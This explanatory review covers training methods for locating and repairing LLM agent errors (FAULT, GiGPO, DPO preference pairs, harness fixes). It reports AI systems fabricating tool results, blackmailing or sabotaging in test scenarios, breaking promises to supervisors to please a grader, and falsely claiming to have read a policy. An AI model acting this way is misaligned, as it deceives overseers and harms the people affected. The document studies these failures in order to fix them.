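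GiGPO's extra comparison raised success rates in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO succeeded on 77.6% of household tasks in ALFWorld and 66.1% of shopping tasks in WebShop, while the better GiGPO version for each benchmark reached 90.8% and 75.2%. All four figures are averages over three training runs. GiGPO needs no additional attempts, and its calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training round.

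GiGPO needs states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states appeared more than once, but a busy website or a large code repository may rarely look exactly the same twice. *PGPO* (2026) describes another weakness. GiGPO's step credit still comes from the final outcome, so when every attempt fails, every discounted reward is zero, and so is the step credit. Training then has no outcome signal on the tasks that the agent cannot yet do.

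### From a diagnosis to a penalty

A diagnosis can distinguish two failed runs with equal rewards. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) use this to train agents. Their method, FAULT, finds the errors, estimates how much harm each type does, and then penalizes the steps where the errors occurred.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the agent's runs (2,880 for ALFWorld) and lists the errors. Each entry names a type of error and a step, and quotes that step word for word. A program rejects an entry if the quote doesn't appear in that step, which removed 4.6% of the 14,484 errors listed. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune the agent's own model to write such diagnoses, and it then diagnoses each of its own runs three times. A diagnosis can still be wrong even if its quote is genuine.

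Knowing that an error occurred doesn't reveal how much it mattered, so the second stage estimates costs from outcomes. For each run, FAULT calculates the rate of each type of error, *x*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *T*, where *n*ₖ is the number of errors of type *k* and *T* is the number of steps. It gives each type a coefficient βₖ and scores a run as the sum of βₖ*x*ₖ over all types. If *F*(Γ) is the total score of a set of runs Γ, the model's probability that exactly the runs in set *Y* succeeded is

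Pr(*Y*) = exp(*F*(*Y*)) / Σ exp(*F*(Γ)),

where the sum covers every set of the same size from the same task. The fit chooses the coefficients that make the observed successes most probable, with some corrections for small samples.

Suppose one of two attempts at a task succeeded, and the rate of a certain error was 0.1 in the success and 0.3 in the failure. With β = −5, the scores are −0.5 and −1.5, and the formula gives the observed result a probability of 73%. With β = 0, the probability is 50%, so a negative coefficient fits the data better. Comparing only attempts at the same task keeps errors from looking more harmful just because they occurred in hard tasks.

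A negative coefficient becomes a weight between 0 and 1:

*w*ₖ = |βₖ| / (largest |β| among the negative coefficients).

Error types with a positive coefficient get a weight of zero. The weights measure association and can be badly wrong. In ALFWorld, agents often searched places they had already checked. This error's coefficient was slightly positive in the initial data, so it carried no penalty at first. When FAULT refitted the weights during training, it received the largest penalty of any error type.

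In the third stage, FAULT calculates a total penalty for the run and divides it among the cited steps:

*P* = λ × min(1, Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ)

δₜ = *P* × *h*ₜ / Σ*h*.

Here λ is the penalty strength, and *h*ₜ is the sum of the weights of the errors cited at step *t*. For example, a run of 10 steps might have two errors, one of weight 1.0 at step 3 and one of weight 0.4 at step 7. Each error type has a rate of 0.1. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14. Step 3 receives 0.14 × 1.0/1.4 = 0.10, step 7 receives 0.04, and the other eight steps receive nothing.

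The ALFWorld and WebShop runs also multiplied the weight of the earliest error by 1.5, which would raise these penalties to 0.15 and 0.04. In the ALFWorld runs with the larger model, λ was 26.5 during a warm-up, then jumped to 79.5 and fell to zero by the end of training. The reward for success in those runs was 10. To keep a successful run with errors from scoring lower than a failed one, FAULT limits the total penalty to 90% of the difference between the rewards for success and failure.

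The algorithm subtracts each step's penalty from the reward before comparing runs. If the 10-step run above failed along with a second 10-step run that had no diagnosed errors, GRPO would get no training signal from the pair. Under FAULT, the average penalty over the 20 steps is 0.007, so the comparison across runs gives step 3 a credit of −0.093, step 7 −0.033, and every other step +0.007. Any bad steps that the diagnosis missed get this small positive credit too, which is a slight drawback. FAULT also compares steps in similar states, as GiGPO does.

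### How well does FAULT work?

FAULT found a usable difference between attempts in 95% of ALFWorld groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. A difference counted as usable if the credits differed by more than a small threshold, even if the diagnosis was wrong. The 95% figure is based on the diagnoses before they are multiplied by the penalty strength. Based on the penalties FAULT applied, the figure was 84.6%.

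To check whether the penalties hit the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, judge which step was decisive in 300 failed FAULT runs and 300 failed GiGPO runs, without showing it the penalties. The step that FAULT penalised most exactly matched the judge's choice in 82 of its 300 runs, compared with 21 of 300 for GiGPO. GiGPO's heaviest penalty typically came five steps after the judge's choice. The judge's choices are uncertain, since when it labelled 48 runs a second time, its two answers were within one step of each other in only 75% of them.

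In one group, all eight attempts to find and clean some lettuce failed. One agent searched five places and then went back to the fridge, which it had already opened. FAULT assigned 82% of the penalty to that return, and the judge also identified it as the error. Under the definitions used here, the return would be an observation error if the agent's input still contained the earlier visit.

Another run shows that a penalty can fall partly on a useful step. The agent tried to heat a tomato three times without effect, then examined it, read that it was cold, heated it properly and succeeded. About 89% of the penalty went to the three useless attempts, but 10% went to the examination, which made the recovery possible.

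The table gives results for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues trained. "Diagnosis start" means the model had first learned to write diagnoses.

| Training method | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 73.9% | 68.5 | 40.8% |
| GRPO, diagnosis start | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO, diagnosis start | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
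| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

From the same start, FAULT beat GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, or 14 of the 134 test tasks. Each result comes from a single training run. When Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO, its overall ALFWorld scores had standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.7 points across three runs. The gap is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

On search questions, where a run has at most four steps, FAULT did worse than both methods with the diagnosis start. Zhu and colleagues suggest that step penalties help more on longer tasks, because in a short run the final reward already comes close to the error. That seems plausible, though the three benchmarks differ in much more than task length.

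Learning to diagnose may have helped as much as the penalties did. It raised GRPO's ALFWorld score by 22.3 points before FAULT penalized any step. The diagnoses came from a stronger model, and the training data included a few examples of successful actions, so some of this gain may come from ordinary imitation.

### Which part of FAULT made the difference?

Zhu and colleagues also tested versions of FAULT with parts changed, but they warn that these are not matched controls. Several versions differ in more than the named part, and the full method and the version with fixed error weights were run later than the others.

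| Version | ALFWorld success | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.0% | |
| Error weights fixed after the start | 89.6% | No limit on the penalty |
| Constant penalty strength | 79.1% | Earlier run |
| Diagnoser frozen after the start | 82.8% | Earlier run, constant penalty strength |
| Same penalty on every step, with GRPO | 77.6% | Earlier run, different penalty scale and scoring, a failed refit of the weights |

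Updating the error weights made a difference of two tasks out of 134, which is well within the noise. These runs also provide no evidence that the diagnoser needs to keep learning. The version with a frozen diagnoser did worse than the full method, but it also used a constant penalty strength, and it did slightly better than the version where only the penalty strength was changed. The last row is the most important comparison for failure attribution because that version removes the location of the error and keeps the diagnosis, but it also has the most other differences from the full method.

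### Training on a repair

A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. *InT* (2026), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, uses this argument to support learning from proposed corrections. If a better action is available, training can use it and the original action as a preference pair.

The standard method for this is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a state *s*, a better action *a*⁺ and a worse action *a*⁻, it minimises

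−log σ( β log[π(*a*⁺|*s*) / π₀(*a*⁺|*s*)] − β log[π(*a*⁻|*s*) / π₀(*a*⁻|*s*)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed earlier copy, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from the copy. The loss falls as the better action becomes more likely and the worse action less likely, relative to the copy. The steps before the error are part of the shared state, so the loss does not penalize them.

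Developers can obtain the pairs in different ways. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a checker passes or fails each step of a web agent, and a program pairs a passing action with a failing one from another attempt at the same page. The failing action might set a ticket's priority to "Low" when the goal required "High". *EvoCUA* (2026) compares failed runs of computer-use agents with successful ones and makes two kinds of pair. One contrasts the error with the correct action in the same state. The other directly targets recovery failures. It starts one step later, after the error, and ranks stopping to reconsider above carrying on blindly.

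Neither procedure tests whether the preferred action would have saved the run. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, do test this:

1. They collect failed runs from a model with 8 billion parameters.
2. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions.
3. The same Claude model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the original scores low (below 0.45) and some alternative scores high (above 0.65).
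4. They substitute the alternative and let the small model continue by itself.
5. If it succeeds, the alternative and the original action become a preference pair.

The small model has to finish the task itself, so the method avoids teaching it an action whose consequences it can't handle. Training on 671 of these pairs raised accuracy on 103 text-only GAIA questions from 35.9% to 49.5%. Accuracy reached only 38.9% when DPO was applied at every step using Claude's scores without the test. Li and colleagues describe no control in which the model continues from the original action, so some steps may have been confirmed only because the model got lucky on a second try.

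Their pairs cover both planning and execution. In a manual analysis of the candidate steps, the largest category was tool invocation (26.1%), which combines choosing the wrong tool with writing a poor search query. Misunderstanding the task accounted for 13.0%, and another 11.7% were failures to extract information that the agent had found.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that the order of training matters because a model that has chosen the wrong strategy for a maths problem can't reach the answer even if it carries out each step perfectly. Its method therefore trains the choice of strategy first and repairs single steps last. An agent with a bad plan could have the same problem, since a preference pair from step 20 may teach it how to carry out something it should never have started.

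The agent can also practise from just before the error, as *MiRL* (2026) has terminal agents do. One language model flags wrong steps and another groups them by cause. The agent then restarts from just before a common error and earns a reward only if it passes the task's tests and avoids that error. The method keeps only starting points whose commands rerun exactly, so it has the same limits as replay.

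### Feedback, trained locators and scores from the model itself

A located error can also help without any change to the agent's model. For example, AgentDebug gives the agent corrective feedback for a second attempt. This approach is quick and easy to inspect, but the feedback helps only while it stays in the prompt. To make the improvement permanent, a developer would have to store the feedback or train the model on the corrected runs.

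AgenTracer is a trained locator, so its training improves the diagnosis but doesn't change the acting agent. Someone still has to turn its answers into feedback, penalties or preference pairs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that its newer locator, AgentLocate, is about as accurate as AgenTracer on the short runs in Who&When and more accurate than the systems it was compared with on the long ones.

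Both approaches need a diagnosis. "Progress Advantage", which Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, proposed in June 2026, derives a score for each step from the model's own earlier training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards success while penalising the model for moving too far from a reference copy, often the model before this training. In theory, the best model under this rule makes an action more likely than the copy did if it is better than average for the situation, and less likely if it is worse:

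π\*(*a*|*s*) = π₀(*a*|*s*) × exp(*A*(*s*,*a*) / β).

Taking logarithms gives the advantage of an action:

*A*(*s*,*a*) = β log[π\*(*a*|*s*) / π₀(*a*|*s*)].

Anyone with access to both models can therefore score a step by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the step's text. The calculation needs no human labels or extra runs, but it is exact only for a perfectly trained model. Because companies seldom release intermediate versions, Oh and colleagues often had to use an approximate reference copy.

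The score was tested on finished runs. When Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times, choosing the run with the best score gave an average success rate of 62.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for an average run. On the long Who&When runs, picking the lowest-scoring step as the one responsible for the failure was nearly as accurate as AgenTracer, although AgenTracer had been trained for that task.

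Oh and colleagues did not use the score as a reward for training agents, so it is unknown whether it would work as one. It might not, because the score is higher for whatever the earlier training made more likely. If that training taught the model a bad habit, rewarding the same model with the score would probably strengthen the habit.

### How much location error can training tolerate?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested how misplaced step labels affect training. A direct test would retrain the same agent on correct step labels and on versions with some labels deliberately moved, then compare the results. Indirect evidence suggests that training can benefit from imperfect error locations, but that more accurate ones help more.

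In the closest comparison, Li and colleagues skipped the test of whether an alternative action saved the run. This gave them 4,126 preference pairs instead of 671, but accuracy on GAIA after training was 43.6% instead of 49.5%, a difference of only about six questions out of 103. Accuracy was still above the 35.9% from before training, so the unchecked pairs were useful on balance. The unchecked pairs may also be worse in several ways, since some probably mark a harmless step as the error while others offer a replacement that doesn't work.

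*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared restarting from a random step during training with restarting from the step the model identified as its first error. The experiments used reasoning and programming problems, not agent tasks. Random restarts did about as well as ordinary GRPO. Restarts from the identified step gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for one model and six of ten for another, and on programming problems the model learned two to three times faster.

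The model was often wrong about where its error was. In the programming runs, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the model's restarts came too late, so the text being continued already contained the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 16.3% of these cases, compared with 28.7% when the restart came early enough. The late restarts may also have involved harder problems, but it makes sense that they succeeded less often, because the model had to work around its own mistake. Restarting a little too early only means repeating some work.

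FAULT's results are also encouraging. At the start of training, its diagnoser placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's answer only 48% of the time, below Zhu and colleagues' own requirement of 60%, but the agent still improved a great deal. However, FAULT's penalties may have helped partly by discouraging wasteful behaviour in general, which wouldn't require finding the decisive step.

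Whether a locator's mistakes are random or systematic probably matters more than how often it makes them. In a made-up example, every failed run has ten steps and one real error, and training gives one step a penalty of 1. If the locator is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine steps at random, the real error gets an average penalty of 0.40 and each harmless step gets about 0.07. Training is slower but still penalizes the real error most. If the locator instead picks the step after the error whenever it is wrong, that step gets an average penalty of 0.60, more than the error itself. More data would not correct this. The step after an error is also where a good agent might check its work, so the training could discourage recovery.

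Language-model judges may have similar biases. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted two coding agents from different points in 107 failed runs to measure their chance of success at each step. They compared these measurements with the "first mistake" named by four judges. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not drop at the labelled step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Restarting at the point found by measurement raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label slightly reduced it. The newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

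A step can be a real mistake without lowering the chance of success, if the agent would normally recover from it. Penalising it may still make the agent more efficient, but it won't do much to prevent failures. Measuring where the chance of success falls would give better training labels, but it requires many extra runs. *Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) does something similar during training by branching off new attempts at several points. On failed maths problems solved with tools, it found the first irrecoverable step 66.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for a random choice. For an agent whose runs are long or hard to restart, a compromise is to test only the steps that a judge finds suspicious. Li and colleagues' version of this used about 19% more tokens to prepare the training data than scoring every step without a test.

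## Which fix does each kind of error call for?

Training is usually the most expensive way to fix an agent and the hardest to undo, and many errors have a cheaper remedy. For example, an agent may pass a wrong argument to a tool because the tool's description is missing, or report an invented result because of a bug in the harness. Researchers have tested remedies for every kind of error, but they have seldom diagnosed failures first, applied the matching fix, and then checked whether those failures became rarer. Most of their results therefore show only that a remedy helps agents in general.

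### Planning errors

One remedy is to train only the part of the agent that plans. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with AgentFlow, a system of four modules. At each turn, a planner sets a subgoal and picks a tool, an executor runs the tool, and a verifier decides whether the system has enough information to stop. Once it stops, a fourth module writes the answer. All four modules used the same open model with 7 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning updated only the planner. Every turn in a run received the same reward, based only on the final answer, so the method doesn't need labels for individual steps.

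With the untrained planner, the system averaged 38.5% across six benchmarks. Using GPT-4o as the planner raised the average by 5.8 points, and training the original planner with reinforcement learning raised it by 17.2. Training the original planner to imitate GPT-4o's runs lowered the average by 19.0 points. Li and colleagues think imitation taught the planner to reproduce text but not to adapt to tool results or recover from its own mistakes. Imitation can help, as it did when the planner in Plan-and-Act was trained on synthetic plans, but copying a stronger model's runs is unreliable.

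AgentFlow's results don't show whether training the executor would have worked as well. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, made that comparison with a web agent. These are its success rates after three kinds of training:

| What the training updated | Amazon | Google Maps | Coursera | Allrecipes | Mean |
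|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 68.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Executor only | 48.8% | 58.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Both, as one shared model | 48.8% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 13.3% | 40.9% |

Training the planner worked best on average, though much of its lead comes from one site. Wu and colleagues attribute the shared model's weakness to learning two roles at once, so two separately trained models might do better. The benefit of planner training also depended on the starting model. Across a wider set of nine task groups, it raised the success rate of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 27.4% to 35.1%, but one built on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 0.6 points.

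A developer can also have a second model criticise the plan before the agent acts, which modestly improved results in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. But when six open models reconsidered their own next action without a list of error types to look for, five became less accurate, by roughly 7 to 11 points.

If the agent planned for the wrong goal because the request was vague, the easiest fix is a clearer task contract, which is a written statement of the goal and its limits. Wang and colleagues' only evidence for this fix comes from reading logs.

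### Execution errors

Some execution errors disappear when the agent gets a proper description of its tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examines a harness whose prompt listed each tool without its parameters. Agents had to guess the parameter names, and wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. Training could teach a model that one name, but supplying the schema fixes the problem for every tool and model.

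The harness can also check each call against the schema before running it. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a system that holds back calls with missing fields or wrong types, then tries to repair only the faulty call within a fixed budget. This keeps failed calls from filling the agent's context with error messages.

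Schema checks catch malformed tool calls but not badly chosen ones. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave an agent the same information about its tools either as prose or as schemas. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones, and the agent completed no tasks with either format. It used a very small model, with half a billion parameters, so a stronger agent might have completed some tasks when given schemas.

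Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong value, for example from London to Manchester, and compared the run with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A schema check would accept Manchester because it is a real city. Catching the error requires comparing the call with the user's request or testing the call first. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator that gives agents feedback on their tool calls. In 47 cases where an agent succeeded only with this feedback, the corrections covered incomplete plans and wrong tools as well as wrong arguments.

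Practice on tool use is the slower option. *WebAnchor* (2026) trains an executor to follow a plan that earlier training has improved, and *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains the executor first while the planner stays fixed. WebAnchor's reward depends only on the final answer, so its executor could also earn it by departing from a bad plan. PACT, the phone-app study, gives clearer evidence that training improves execution, because the trained model chose the right command more often with the stated plan kept fixed.

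### Observation errors

Changing what the tool returns looks like the best first fix for observation errors. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents invented fewer answers when a tool returned an explicit refusal than when it returned misleading partial data. General instructions to be careful helped less, and a prompt telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference in Kraishan's experiment.

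Re-checking the environment can help, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, fresh observations also caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. It therefore makes sense to re-check only when a false belief would be harmful, such as just before a payment.

Gurram also tested a monitor that ran in microseconds and withheld suspicious answers. It reduced the number of wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have, so a developer who counted only wrong answers would have mistakenly thought it worked.

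### Fabrication

Some fabrication should be fixed first in the harness. In Gurram's study, agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because a model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness would accept the answer without running the call. The model still invented the result, but the harness could cut off the reply after the tool call and run the call.

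If the tool really is missing, the agent has to say so. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-5 declined 75% of the tasks from which the researchers had removed a necessary tool, far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The two models differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't show which training would help. Any test of such training should also include tasks where the tool is available, because otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every task.

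Another proposal is to store a fact only if it has a recorded source. Wang and colleagues did not test this, though their annotations support it. The rule would have to allow for calculated values, which caused false alarms when Kaynar and colleagues ran a similar check on final answers.

### Recovery failures

An agent trained only on error-free runs has little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes. Training on runs that contain an error and its repair gives it that chance. The faulty step can stay in the context while the model learns only from the steps that follow, so that it doesn't learn to make the error. EvoCUA and MiRL, described earlier, build training cases around the point where an agent went wrong.

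Training an agent with reinforcement learning on its own runs also exposes it to its own errors. In one example from AgentFlow, the planner kept repeating errors before training, but after training it tried a new approach when two attempts had failed. Li and colleagues present this as a sign of better self-correction, though they chose the example themselves. There seems to be little direct evidence of how much any of these methods reduces recovery failures in particular.

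The training runs should probably include whatever revealed the error, such as a failed test. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside evidence, and do better with it. They cite a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the most accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors that stronger models still make are harder to find. A model that learns to revise its work without such evidence might start to doubt correct steps.

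### When should a correct diagnosis not lead to training?

Even a diagnosis that names the right step can be a poor reason to train on that step, most clearly when the fault lies in the harness, the request or the grader. Gurram found that the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. Scoring agents against those lists would have lowered their measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, so training on them would have penalised many correct runs.

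The error may also be rare noise. If an agent usually succeeds when it continues from the same point with no correction, it can already handle that step, and a retry or a check before irreversible actions takes less effort than training. But an error that is rare at each step can still be common over a long run, and may then be worth training on.

Finally, the agent may have lacked information. If a shop's order record is wrong, refunding the amount it shows is reasonable, and penalising the agent for doing so could teach it to distrust good records or to guess. If the agent could have asked for the missing information, training it to recognise gaps may still be worthwhile. GPT-5 declined only 40% of *Agent Planning Benchmark*'s tasks with missing information, compared with 80% of those with contradictory constraints.

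### Learning only the tested cases

Training can remove an error from a test without changing much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ethical failures. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and the model did so in 22% of runs.

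Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. A dataset about a twenty-eighth the size of that larger set, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked equally well. The model trained on it also did better in a separate audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour.

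The quality of the explanations was crucial. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

These experiments concern moral choices by older models, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on ordinary planning or execution errors. Training an agent to explain why it should check a payment record might carry over to other records better than training it to copy a thousand correct refunds, but that is a guess. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). Using it on a broad weakness is risky because the test then stops detecting a problem that remains elsewhere.

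### Learning to please the grader

An agent may also learn what its grader rewards instead of what its developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

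In one coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish the task only by using it. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar change in a second test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

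The experiment didn't involve training on error diagnoses, and released models also receive safety training. But a language model judge that reads runs and penalises the errors it finds is also a grader. An agent trained against it could learn to avoid the errors the judge detects, or to describe its work in ways the judge doesn't penalise. The judge's error counts would then fall even if the agent was no more reliable.

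Graders can accept wrong answers. Gurram rescored 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash with a program that checked the tool calls, the resulting state and the values in the answer. The program accepted only 5.6% of the runs, whereas a simple text-matching rule had rated 63.4% correct. Training on the text-matching rule would have rewarded many wrong answers. Rewards are safer when they are based on evidence that an agent's wording can't change, such as the final contents of a database.

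### A repair procedure

These results suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Count the failures by kind, after separating out faults in the request, harness and grader, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
2. Replay some failures from each large group, with the original action as a control.
3. Choose the cheapest fix that addresses the cause. Software, tool descriptions and instructions normally come before training.
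4. Test the fix on fresh tasks and on behaviour it was not supposed to change, using at least one check that played no part in the training.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar process at Anthropic, in which researchers form hypotheses about the cause and test them by experiment before applying a fix to a full training run.

Suppose an online shop's support agent fails 100 of 500 tasks. All the numbers here are invented.

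| Kind | Failures | What the team finds | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness or grader fault | 12 | The grader skipped runs that ended early | Repair the grader and rescore |
| Defective request | 8 | The form allows a missing order number | Make the field compulsory |
| Planning error | 30 | Usually a refund before the agent has read the policy | Add the required order to the instructions |
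| Execution error | 18 | 13 wrong parameter names and 5 isolated slips | Supply schemas and check amounts before payment |
| Observation error | 12 | The agent takes the list price for the payment | Show the amount paid first |
| Fabrication | 12 | 10 cases where the harness skipped the tool call | Run the call before accepting an answer |
| Recovery failure | 8 | The agent repeats a call after a vague error message | Return a specific message |

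The team replays ten of the planning failures, with five continuations for each version of the action. When the agent reads the policy first, 34 of 50 continuations succeed, compared with 8 of 50 after the original action, a gain of 52 percentage points. For the five isolated slips, 20 of 25 continuations succeed with the correction and 18 of 25 without it. The agent normally gets those steps right, so the team doesn't train on them.

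After the first round of fixes, the agent fails 50 of 500 fresh tasks. Of these failures, 24 are planning errors, mostly because the agent now reads the policy but misapplies its exceptions. The instructions are already clear, so training the planner is reasonable. The trained version fails 35 of another 500 tasks, but a difference of 15 could be chance. The team therefore runs both versions on the same 1,500 new tasks. The untrained version fails 148 and the trained version fails 101, which is much stronger evidence that training helped.

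Two further checks show that the trained agent now passes 11% of routine questions to a human, up from 3%, and that in 6 of 40 sampled runs it claims to have read the policy when the log contains no call to read it. The false claims probably arose because the judge used in training rewarded that sentence. The team adds routine questions to the training tasks, makes the reward depend on whether the log records the call, and trains the planner again before releasing it.
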